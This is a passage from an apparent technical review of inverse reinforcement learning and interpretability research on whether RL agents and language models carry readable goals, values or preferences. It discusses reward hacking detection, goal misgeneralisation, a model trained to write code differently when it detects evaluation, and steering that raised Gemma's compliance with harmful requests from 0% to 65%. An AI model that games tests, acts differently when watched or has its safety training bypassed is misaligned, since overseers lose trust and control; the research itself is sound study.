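Limiting the size of the rewards doesn't help much. If each reward must lie between −3 and 3, then $k$ lies between −0.8 and 3. The worst case is now −0.8 for either action, and tossing a coin is still the best choice.

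### Assumptions that narrow the set

Economists usually fix the reward of one action in each state. Kang gives the example of a well-known model of when to replace bus engines, in which the payoff from replacing an engine is fixed in advance rather than estimated. van der Laan and colleagues generalise this to fixing the average reward under some reference policy. Either normalisation leaves exactly one reward function. In the two-door level, setting the reward in both rooms to zero forces $k = 0$, which implies that the agent likes going right.

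Assuming instead that reward depends only on the state gives the opposite answer. Under this assumption, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a popular machine-learning method, can separate reward from long-run value. Going left and going right must then earn the same reward, so $k = 2.2$ and the agent likes the coin room. Kang shows that this method also needs deterministic transitions, suitable connections between states and training that reaches an exact optimum. If any of these conditions fails, the reward is ambiguous again.

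Observers can also prefer simple rewards. Shehab and colleagues study rewards that may change over time and look for the explanation with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the episode, extending each interval for as long as one constant reward can explain the policy. This finds an exact solution efficiently. They also try to build the reward from as few features as possible. However, simplicity may not settle the question. In the two-door level, preferring rewards with few non-zero entries would rule out most values of $k$ but leave 0 and 2.2, which lead to opposite predictions after the swap.

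Watching the policy in a second environment is the most informative option. After the swap, the log-odds of going right are $2.2 - 2k$, so observing the policy there determines $k$. Langosco and colleagues ran this kind of test in the coin game when they let the agent walk through the final wall, and it kept going.

This inference assumes that the agent pursues the same reward in both environments and knows where its actions lead. A network that has never seen the doors swapped might go right because it expects to find the coin there. An observer who assumed it knew about the swap would wrongly infer $k = 0$, meaning that it didn't care about the coin. We could check what a planner expected by inspecting its transition model, but an end-to-end policy has no separate transition model, so it is hard to tell a mistaken expectation from an unintended goal.

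### A reward from next-token probabilities

*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to language models. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. Transitions are deterministic because the chosen token is added to the text. A language model computes a number called a logit for each possible token and converts the logits to probabilities using the softmax formula above, so the logits can serve as $Q$. Training a model to predict the next token maximises the same likelihood as an established method of inverse reinforcement learning, so the logits solve that method's problem.

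Adding up the resulting token rewards for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives

$$\hat r(x,y) = \alpha \log \pi(y \mid x) + V(x),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the scale. Li and colleagues call this the endogenous reward. For a given prompt, it ranks responses by how likely the model is to produce them. With $\alpha = 1$, a response with a probability of one in a thousand has a reward 2.3 higher than a response with a probability of one in ten thousand.

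*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the derivation assumes the training text came from near-optimal experts. This is plausible for carefully chosen demonstrations but much less so for web text, where a popular misconception may be more common than its correction and would then get a higher reward.

The division of reward between tokens is also arbitrary. Adding 5 to every logit at one position changes none of the model's probabilities, but it moves 5 units of reward from the previous token to the current one. *LC-ERD* (2026) argues that the reward is nevertheless unique, but it gets this uniqueness through another normalisation, choosing the smallest reward function that fits.

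Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could recover the true reward even with full knowledge of the expert's policy. They instead bound the error in the predicted probability that the expert would prefer one response to another. This error is at most $\alpha H \varepsilon / 2$, where $H$ is the number of tokens and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the log-probability of any token. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound reaches 1 at 200 tokens. An error in a probability can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no useful limit for longer responses.

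The paper reports that the endogenous reward beat prompting language models to act as judges, and could also beat reward models trained on human labels. The formula covers an existing method that asks a model whether an answer is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. This method can work well, but it measures how the model judges answers, and a model may judge accurately while pursuing something else when it writes its own.

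### Reconstructing the training reward

Other researchers have trained language models on a known reward and then tried to reconstruct it from the models' outputs. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to produce less toxic text. For each model, they then trained a linear layer on top of the original model's internal representations to score non-toxic outputs from the PPO-trained model higher than toxic outputs from the original.

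The resulting reward functions classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one. Joselowitz and colleagues also used them to train new models. The table shows how often these produced toxic text on a standard set of prompts:

| Model | Before training | Trained on the original reward | Trained on the recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
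| 70 million parameters | 12.38% | 6.71% | 6.15% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.65% | 22.16% | 22.29% |

The recovered reward worked about as well as the original, though for the larger model neither made much difference.

It is less clear that the method recovered the reward the models had been trained on. The researchers had sorted the examples by toxicity, so a layer that had only learned to detect toxic text would also have done well. The recovered rewards classified sentences slightly better than the original reward, whereas an exact reconstruction would have repeated the original's mistakes. Training also produced a different reward function after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of the good ones performed similarly but assigned quite different rewards, with some mainly penalising toxic sentences and others mainly rewarding non-toxic ones. Joselowitz and colleagues suggest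 limiting the range of rewards to reduce this ambiguity, or combining several reward functions in an ensemble.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) avoid sorting the examples by hand. They give the same prompt to a model before and after RLHF, then train a separate network to pick out one post-RLHF response from among four pre-RLHF ones. The network can do this well only if its scores reflect how much more likely RLHF has made each response. In theory, this quantity equals DPO's implicit reward, but the method needs only samples of text, and the separate network is easier to analyse.

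The researchers tested the method with Llama-2-7B and five known reward models. The reconstructed and original rewards had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 and agreed on 84% to 88% of response pairs. The researchers then trained new policies on the reconstructed rewards. GPT-4 preferred the new policies' responses to those of the original RLHF models 46% to 49% of the time, close to the 50% expected from identical models.

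Beigi and colleagues look for reward hacking by splitting the reconstructed reward into contributions from individual features. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and flag the features that contribute unusually strongly to the reward of known hacked responses. In a model that had learned to write long answers, they found 22 such features, including ones for restating points and adding unnecessary caveats. The total contribution of the flagged features can also be used to detect hacking. It ranks a hacked response above a normal one 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the type of hacking, compared with 68% to 72% for the original reward score.

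The method needs perhaps 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so it is less useful for kinds of hacking that nobody has anticipated. The reconstructed reward also explains only what changed during RLHF, so it can miss a goal the model had before it.

A deeper problem with using these results as evidence about a policy's effective goal is that both groups judged success largely by how well the reconstruction matched the training reward or its labels. If a policy has misgeneralised, an accurate account of its goal should disagree with the training reward in some situations. In the coin game, a method that looked only at the training levels could reconstruct a reward for reaching the coin and score perfectly, even though the policy would run past the coin if someone moved it.

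### Estimating costs from decisions

Inverse reinforcement learning is easier when each decision stands alone and the reward has only a few unknown parts. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied a problem of this kind in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They gave simplified medical cases involving heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever or a crying infant to DeepSeek R1, Llama-4 Scout and GPT-5 in two settings. Each model estimated the probability of illness and, in a separate query, chose whether to diagnose illness, rule it out or defer the decision.

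The researchers then looked for the costs that best explained the choices, using the economists' version of the soft-optimal model. They set the cost of a correct diagnosis to zero. This left the costs of a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral to estimate, and only the ratios between these three matter.

Leaving deferral aside, suppose a model thinks that a patient is ill with probability $p$. Diagnosing illness has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ and ruling it out has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$, where $c_{FP}$ is the cost of a false alarm and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a missed illness. These are equal when

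$$p = \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}.$$

A model that switches between the two diagnoses at 20% therefore acts as if missing an illness were four times as bad as a false alarm. This assumes that the model acts on the probability it reports. If it reported 20% but acted on a belief of 50%, the same choices would imply that the two errors were equally bad. Yamin and colleagues therefore varied how they asked for the probabilities and added noise to the answers, and their results did not change significantly.

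The test of coherence was how often a model's decision was the best one given its reported probability and the estimated costs. The models were substantially but not perfectly consistent. The estimated costs also helped predict how much a model's decisions would improve if it adopted different costs. But every model struggled to describe the costs implied by its own decisions and to follow instructions to use different ones, so a developer can't rely on asking these models what they are trading off, or on a prompt to change it.

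### When preferences don't motivate

These costs describe one kind of decision. If an estimated preference is part of a model's effective goal, it should also influence the model's other decisions. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven language models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026).

The researchers first asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as different policies or saving the lives of people of different nationalities. From these choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, which predicted the model's choices on new pairs with 94.4% accuracy on average. They then gave the models four writing tasks, framed as competitions. The prompt said a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work was chosen as the best. The model had ranked this outcome highly in one version and low in the other. Three language-model judges compared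 the two resulting pieces of work without knowing which was which.

| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome vs low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort vs no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer vs "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome vs no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit from a preferred outcome. The other comparisons rule out some simple explanations for this. The models could improve their work when told to try harder, and the judges could notice the improvement. The models also took some account of the sponsor, since they did worse work when success would fund something harmful.

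It is still possible that the models didn't believe in the sponsor, or that their preferences influence decisions but not effort. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. In any case, a utility function that predicts 94% of choices in one format may predict almost nothing about behaviour in another. An uncertainty set built around the estimated utilities could therefore be very narrow and still predict the model's behaviour poorly.

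### Using a recovered reward

A recovered reward is probably most useful to someone deciding whether to deploy a policy, and she doesn't need to know the one true reward to use it. If $k = 0$ and $k = 2.2$ both fit the policy in the two-door level but predict different behaviour when the doors are swapped, she should test it with the doors swapped. If she can't run that test, she can assume the worse prediction is right and keep the policy out of places where the doors might be swapped.

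Estimating a policy's reward doesn't make the policy more cautious, because the policy doesn't use the estimate. A separate planner could choose actions by their worst case across the recovered rewards, but it would be guarding against uncertainty about what the *policy* pursues. BROIL does a similar calculation with its posterior over a demonstrator's reward, which makes sense when the demonstrator is a person whose wishes the agent should serve. If the demonstrator is a network that runs to the wall, the planner will try to reach the wall under every plausible interpretation of the network's behaviour.

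The recovered reward can also help retrain the policy. In one repair, Beigi and colleagues trained a model on the reconstructed reward with a penalty for the features they had linked to hacking. The model's refusal rate fell from 23.4% to 8.2% on harmless requests and rose from 89.8% to 91.2% on harmful ones. This worked because people had supplied examples of bad responses that scored well. The model's behaviour showed which features earned reward, but the examples were needed to identify the ones the designers didn't want.

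## Do networks trained by reinforcement learning contain a readable goal?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a policy's behaviour. Anyone with access to the network can also examine its activations, the numbers its internal units compute when choosing an action. If the activations encoded a goal, reading it could settle questions that behaviour leaves open, such as whether the agent's goal in the two-door level is to reach the coin or to go right.

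### Reading and editing activations

The usual tool for reading activations is a probe. Researchers run the network on many inputs, record the activations $h_\ell$ at some layer $\ell$, and label each input with the property they are looking for, such as the coin's position. They then fit a small model, usually a linear one:

$$\hat y = g(W h_\ell + b)$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are the fitted weights, and $g$ converts the scores into a prediction. The network itself doesn't change. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, a simple formula can extract the property from that layer.

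This doesn't mean the network uses the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that a layer can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads. To test for use, researchers edit the activations and see how the output changes. They can overwrite an activation by hand, add a vector to a layer, or paste in activations recorded on a different input.

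Probing and editing often give conflicting results. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the parts of the representation corresponding to the objects, but replacing those parts didn't change the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) found a similar gap in a model that inferred how expert its conversation partner was. Probes read this best at layer 8, where editing it had no effect, and edits began to have an effect only near layer 36. In earlier work summarised in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Elazar and colleagues deleted the information that probes had found and measured how much performance fell. They found that how well a probe could read a property was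 a poor guide to how much the task depended on it.

An edit to a network's activations can change its behavior as expected and still mislead researchers about its goal. Suppose a network for the coin game has one activation $h_1$ for closeness to the wall and another, $h_2$, for closeness to the coin, and that only $h_1$ affects its tendency to move right. In the training levels the two are always equal, so a probe trained to measure closeness to the coin could compute $\tfrac12 h_1 + \tfrac12 h_2$ and always be correct. Adding the probe's vector to the activations would raise both $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the agent would move right more often. A researcher might conclude that the network seeks the coin. To find the mistake, she would have to use levels where the coin has moved, or edit $h_2$ alone and see that the agent's behavior doesn't change.

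### Where the cheese is

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues trained. The agent is a mouse looking for cheese, which was always in the top-right 5×5 squares during training. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes goes to the top-right corner.

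The researchers collected 5,239 runs in which the routes to the cheese and the corner fork at some square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Its choice could be predicted with 82.4% accuracy from the distance between the cheese and the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The last of these is odd, because only the number of steps affects the discounted reward. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby triggers the mouse to pursue it. But leaving out the straight-line distance from the fork lowers the accuracy only to 81.7%, so the evidence for that explanation is weak.

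A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations that roughly maps onto the maze. The researchers inspected the grids and found 11 channels that were most active where the cheese was. They then replaced these channels' activations with those from other mazes. The most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not entirely, through the cheese's location.

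Away from the fork, the difference was smaller. Pasting in activations from a maze with randomly placed cheese changed the action probabilities by an average of 1.26% across all the squares in a maze, compared with 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place. For 11 other channels chosen at random, both figures were about 0.6%.

In the most striking experiment, the researchers set just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to +5.5, and the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze. They measured success by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the steps on the direct path to the chosen square. In 13×13 mazes with the cheese removed, this averaged 0.647 for the single edit and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. At 0.647 per step, the mouse has about a 1.3% chance of following a ten-step path without pausing or turning back, though it may still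 get there eventually.

The edit steered the mouse less reliably to squares farther from its usual route, which runs from the bottom left to the top right. It made the mouse more likely to reach every square, but distant squares remained hard to reach. When the researchers pasted in activations from mazes with cheese in the bottom right, the mouse still mostly went to the top right. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese's location.

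These channels seem to represent where the cheese is, but not how much the mouse "wants" it. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector" by taking the activations for a maze with cheese and subtracting those for the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector while the agent ran often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, but adding it didn't make the mouse seek cheese more, as it should have if the vector controlled the strength of a goal. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner made the mouse more likely to go there, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to.

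The edits therefore move the apparent target, while the rest of the network still determines when the mouse goes for the cheese and when it goes for the corner. Someone would need to know that trade-off to predict the mouse's behaviour in a new maze. An earlier post on the same work, also titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, includes a correction. The researchers had expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal, and had dismissed mazes that didn't fit as exceptions. They later decided that the agent's goals were richer than any combination of the two.

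### Plans without a planner

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. A type of recurrent network called DRC plays the game well after model-free training, and it solves more levels when it gets extra computation before its first move. This looks like planning, but nobody built a planner into the network.

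Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plans. They trained one probe to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both probes could also predict "never". Each used only the 32 activations at that square. These probes did far better than probes given the raw observation, so the network had computed information about its future moves that a linear formula couldn't get directly from the board.

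Together, the predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent sometimes drops a blocked route for a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate.

To test whether the plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They added the probes' "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level the long way:

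| Layer edited | Agent's route | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the agent acts on these plans. But an edit counted only if the agent still got every box onto a target, so the edits changed only the route.

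Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analyzed another DRC network and found that it stores its plans more simply than the probes suggested. Of its 96 channels, 59 are "path channels", most of which represent movement in one direction. A high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means the network will push a box right from there. Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 path channels chosen at random cut it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels explains only part of the difference.

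Editing the box channels directly made the agent take a different action that the researchers had chosen 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits based on probes. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan, as the coin probe did with $h_2$.

Taufeeque and colleagues could then read much of the planning method from the network's weights. Some weights start short path segments at boxes and targets. Others extend each segment one square at a time, and these encode that pushing a box right moves it one square to the right. They regard these weights as part of a learned transition model, although the training involved no model. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a segment and erase it, so another route can take over. If two routes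 leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one stays active. When the researchers removed the weights connecting the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

### Is this a value function?

Taufeeque and colleagues call this last part "sort of a value function" in their slides on the same research, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*. The comparison has some merit, because activation spreads back from targets and obstacles much as a value function carries reward back to earlier states, and the network uses that activation to choose between competing routes.

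But the activations don't measure reward. They don't reflect that each step in the game reduces the reward by 0.1, which should make a route ten steps longer worth one point less. The network usually takes the shorter route because its segments meet first. The researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The competition also has built-in biases, such as a slight advantage for "down" over "right", which can determine which of two equally good routes the agent takes.

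Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Their evidence for the search is strong. A pessimist would also need to compare options by their worth under each reward hypothesis, with a bound on the error. A path channel indicates which push comes next, and competition between routes determines which one the network keeps, but we don't know what a 10% higher activation means in units of reward. The probes' accuracy measures how well they predict the agent's moves, so it doesn't provide the error bound. Other channels mark the targets' positions, but they are more like the mouse's cheese channels than a measure of what the targets are worth.

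The network has an output that estimates return, because the training method needed a critic. Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably counts the active squares in the path channels. This output summarizes the plan, and the network doesn't use it to choose between routes.

Decoded plans could still help with a problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where a mistaken expectation can look like an unintended goal. If an agent goes through the right-hand door after someone has swapped the rooms, a decoded map that still has the coin on the right would point to a mistake. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies this idea to a language model moving around a grid, decoding its map of the surroundings and its plans so that researchers can judge its actions against that map as well as the true layout.

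### Searches that found no goal

*Searching for Goals* describes an attempt to find goals in a less tidy setting. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained by PPO to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which players gather resources, craft tools and fight monsters. Linear probes on the agent's activations predicted its likely goals with high accuracy, but so did probes given only the raw observation. A player's surroundings and inventory often make the next sensible task obvious. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

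The results support a weaker claim than the author's conclusion that the agent doesn't appear to represent explicit goals in its activations. A network's activations can't contain more information about the world than its inputs do, so a probe can show only that the network has made something easier to read. Here the candidate goals were already easy to read from the inputs, so the network had little room to make them easier. The failed edits are stronger evidence against a goal representation, but only against a linear representation of the goals on the author's list.

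A second approach worked better. The author fine-tuned copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one for killing cows, and transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to match the fine-tuned copy. The author interprets these weights as reflexes tied to particular goals, with no sign of long-term planning that could be redirected to an arbitrary goal. Since the new reward came from the fine-tuning, the transplant shows how easily the agent can acquire a goal, but not which goal it had before.

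An update on a separate search, in a tiny grid world with coloured keys, reports more hopeful results, but its author had not yet looked inside the network. The author trained an agent for 15 short rounds with a high reward for the purple key, then 15 for the blue key, and kept alternating. After a slow start, the agent mostly did well on whichever key had just been rewarded, although 15 rounds were too few to learn either task from scratch. The author took this as a sign of a separate goal component that training could switch. But the agent could also have kept its skill at moving around and relearned only which key to pick up. Distinguishing between these explanations would require finding the component and editing it.

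### Subgoals learned by imitation

Networks can also acquire something like a goal by predicting what others do. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained a transformer to predict the next action of expert agents on a 7×7 grid and, with a small weight, the next observation. Each expert visited coloured squares in a set order, which the researchers treated as a sequence of subgoals. Each of the four possible subgoals consisted of two colours in a row. The data contained no rewards and no labels for the subgoals.

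Linear probes could read the current subgoal from the transformer's activations with an accuracy that rose from 30% in the early layers to about 50% around the middle, compared with 25% for random guessing. That is low for a quantity that is supposed to guide behaviour, but some of the error is probably unavoidable because an expert's first moves may fit several subgoals. The probes put more probability on the right subgoal as evidence accumulated.

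Kobayashi and colleagues then kept the transformer's own weights fixed and trained a controller for each subgoal, a matrix $U$ that changes the activations $e$ at one layer to $e + Ue$. By switching on the right controllers in the right order, they could make the transformer complete a sequence of twelve colours, although the sequences in its training data had only six. Probes could read the subgoal from the middle of the network up to the last layer, but controllers worked best in the middle, so again the best place to read a subgoal was not necessarily the best place to change it.

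The researchers trained these controllers to produce the right behaviour, so their success shows that the network can pursue each subgoal on demand. It is less direct evidence that the signal the probes detect normally drives the network's actions. In a harder version with a simulated four-legged robot, a second network learned to produce controllers without subgoal labels. Inserting one of its codes for "go to blue" partway through a run modestly raised the success rate, from 23% to 36%.

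The transformer's representation is also a guess about the expert's subgoal. It has learned which colour the expert is probably heading for, because this helps to predict the expert's next move. When the transformer acts on its own, the same guess may work as its own subgoal, but it does not represent why an expert would want to reach that colour.

### Location, plan, subgoal or value

| Network | What researchers decoded | Did edits change behaviour? |
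|---|---|---|
| Maze | Location of a target | Yes, but less so far from the usual route |
| Sokoban (Bush and colleagues) | Plan | Yes, in 56% to 99% of test levels |
| Sokoban (Taufeeque and colleagues) | Plan, and competition between routes | Yes, more reliably than with probes |
| Craftax | Candidate goals, no better than from the observation | No |
| Imitation on a grid | Current subgoal | Yes, using separately trained controllers |

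The competition between routes in Sokoban comes closest to a value, but its scale doesn't match the reward. The strongest causal evidence is for plans, perhaps because plans are easy to check. A researcher who edits a plan knows which squares the agent should cross next. To test a value the same way, a researcher would have to edit it and check that the agent's choices changed by the right amounts across many situations, and none of these experiments tried that.

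The successes also came from settings that made the search easier. The maze and Sokoban networks are convolutional, so their channels line up with the board and researchers can see which square is marked. In the imitation study, the researchers had designed the four subgoals, so they knew what labels to give the probes. For the coin game, researchers would have had to think of both the coin and the wall. Even then, a probe for the coin might have found nothing, because tests of one such agent suggested that its features didn't represent the coin.

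## Do language models carry a readable signal of value or preference?

Language models have no maze or game board that we can compare their activations with, and researchers have tried to decode several different things from those activations. Suppose a model is fixing a faulty program, and its effective goal is to make the tests pass by any means. Its activations might let us read the probability that the tests will pass, whether the model would rather fix this program than write a poem, or which line it is about to change. Even if all three readings were accurate, we would need to know the content of its objective to predict that it would cheat on the tests.

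### The chance of success

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to predict whether a model will solve a problem. The state $s_t$ is the problem plus whatever the model has written so far, and the reward $r$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The probe is a two-layer network that takes the activations at one layer and returns an estimate $V(s_t)$. Like a critic, it learns by temporal-difference learning, which pulls each estimate towards the next one and the last estimate towards the actual grade, by minimising

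$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})\big]^2 + \big[r - V(s_T)\big]^2.$$

The language model's own weights stay fixed.

Each layer passes on a list of thousands of numbers, which Xu and colleagues call neurons. They removed those with the smallest weights in the probe and found that the probe predicted about as well with fewer than 1% of them. They call the rest "value neurons". Before the model has written anything, the probe's predictions are only moderately good. Given one problem that the model would solve and one that it wouldn't, the probe ranked them correctly about 67% of the time, averaged over four models and two benchmarks. Ranking problems by question length gave 62%. By the end of the response, the probe mostly scored above 80%.

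To test whether the network uses these neurons, Xu and colleagues set 1% of the neurons in a single layer to zero and measured accuracy on 500 maths problems. They repeated this for four layers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Neurons set to zero | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random neurons | 74.6% |
| Neurons chosen by a probe for the next token | 76.4% |
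| Neurons with the largest weights | 71.6% |
| Neurons chosen by Wanda, a pruning method | 65.8% |

Removing the value neurons in one layer cut accuracy to 1.2%. Removing them in another layer cut accuracy on school maths from 93.0% to 52.8%, but changed scores on two tests of factual recall by less than four points.

Xu and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary. Probes trained on different sets of responses might select different neurons. The value neurons may also overlap with those that have unusually large activations, and zeroing those could disrupt the network whatever they represent. Wanda, which takes the size of activations into account, reduced accuracy more than any other control, to 48.2% in one layer.

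The factual-recall result doesn't settle this, because recalling a fact probably takes fewer steps than solving a maths problem. If the damage spoiled one step in 20, a one-step answer would be unaffected 95% of the time, but a 20-step solution only 36% of the time. A fall to 1.2% also seems too large for a model that has lost only its estimate of how well it is doing.

Xu and colleagues also found "dopamine neurons", named after brain cells that respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. A probe on these neurons predicts how much each new paragraph changes the probability of a correct answer. They measured the true change by having the model finish the solution several times from each paragraph break. Choosing among four candidate next steps with the probe gave an average accuracy of 72.3% on three models, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random. Choosing by the trained model's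 implicit reward relative to its base model gave only 63.5%.

So the probes can be useful, but they predict success on a task that the researchers graded, which is not the same as measuring the model's preferences. If the researchers had given wrong answers a reward of 1 and right answers 0, the same method would have produced a probe for failure. Similarly, if the activations of a wall-seeking agent in the coin game record where the coin is, a probe could learn to predict whether the agent will get the coin. The probe would correctly return a low value whenever the coin lay off the agent's route, but the agent would still run past the coin.

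### Being on the right track

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for a more general signal of whether the model's current approach is working. They used 300 invented conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. For the first paragraph the player wrote after discovering the rule, they averaged the activations of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, over the words after the dash and subtracted the average over the words before it. They averaged these differences over conversations to get a direction in activation space, which they call the value axis. The axis also separated words before the rule was met from words after it in conversations with 25 new rules.

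On difficult maths problems, the model's position along this axis fell just before it wrote something like "Wait" and changed course. It was higher when the model answered "yes" to whether its solution was correct. The pattern reversed when the model was asked whether its solution was *incorrect*, so the axis doesn't simply register agreement. Steering upwards made the model backtrack less and express more confidence, and steering downwards did the opposite. In programming tasks, steering upwards led to shorter code with fewer comments.

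This sounds close to a value function, and training on preferences affects the reading. Jiang and colleagues used DPO to train 50 copies of the model, each to pick a particular word from lists. That word had the highest reading of all the options in 21% of trials before training, about what chance would give, and in 36.2% afterwards. When 20 of these copies had to use their preferred word in variable names, they also wrote fewer comments, as if they had become more confident in the code.

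But using steering to raise the value of an option in the user's list didn't make the model choose that option more often. Jiang and colleagues take this to mean that the axis reflects the model's confidence in its own course of action rather than how desirable an option is. A model that had found a way to cheat on the tests might therefore score as high on the axis as one that had found the bug.

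Jiang and colleagues suggest checking whether models trained to misbehave assign higher value to misbehaviour. A related experiment of theirs shows why the result might be hard to interpret. They examined a model that other researchers had trained to treat any mention of a fictional company as a sign of evaluation, and to write code differently when evaluated. Its value readings were about 0.7 standard deviations higher for evaluation prompts than for deployment prompts. They suggest that the model may associate evaluation with reward, or that the evaluation task may simply have had a clearer criterion for success.

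Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, found a similar signal with a different method. They trained language models in a maze designed to have no emotional or semantic associations, then extracted one vector for rewarded paths and another for punished ones. Steering with the punishment vector on unrelated tasks caused backtracking, refusals and expressions of uncertainty, while the reward vector had the opposite effects. These effects also appeared in models that had never trained in the maze, so the researchers argue that reinforcement learning used an existing signal of how well things are going relative to the system's goals. If they are right, the signal isn't tied to any particular goal, so it can serve a new one, but reading it would not reveal which goal the model has.

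### Preference between tasks

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, including maths problems, ordinary user requests and harmful requests. They used these choices to estimate a utility for each task. They then showed the model one task at a time, recorded its activations at the end of the prompt, and fitted a linear probe to predict the task's utility from those activations. They call the probe's weights the preference vector.

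On new tasks, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the utilities for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers tested the probe on a topic excluded from its training data, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. A probe that used a separate model's encoding of the task text did worse, so the vector probably reflects more than the subject matter. The probe's predictions also changed with the model's preferences. When the researchers told the model in a prompt that it adored cheese, the predictions for tasks about cheese rose along with the model's tendency to choose them.

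Gilg and colleagues then steered Gemma by adding the vector to the activations for one task in a pair and subtracting it from those for the other. As the strength increased from −6% to +6% of the activations' typical size, the probability of choosing the first task rose from about 1% to 99%. Random vectors had no effect. An earlier report on the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, found a shift of only about 17%, on pairs where the model was already undecided. For the later study, Gilg and colleagues first searched for the layer where steering worked best.

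Adding the same vector throughout the text at a strength of 5% also weakened the effect of Gemma's safety training, raising its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%.

It is less clear that Gemma normally relies on this vector to choose. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from the activations, 98% to 99% of the choices stayed the same, while removing a random direction changed up to a quarter of them. Gemma apparently has other ways to arrive at the same choices. In a small pilot on Qwen, steering at a similar strength shifted choices by at most 6 percentage points, and much stronger steering shifted them by at most 17, even though the probe was more accurate on Qwen than on Gemma.

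### One vector for opposed preferences

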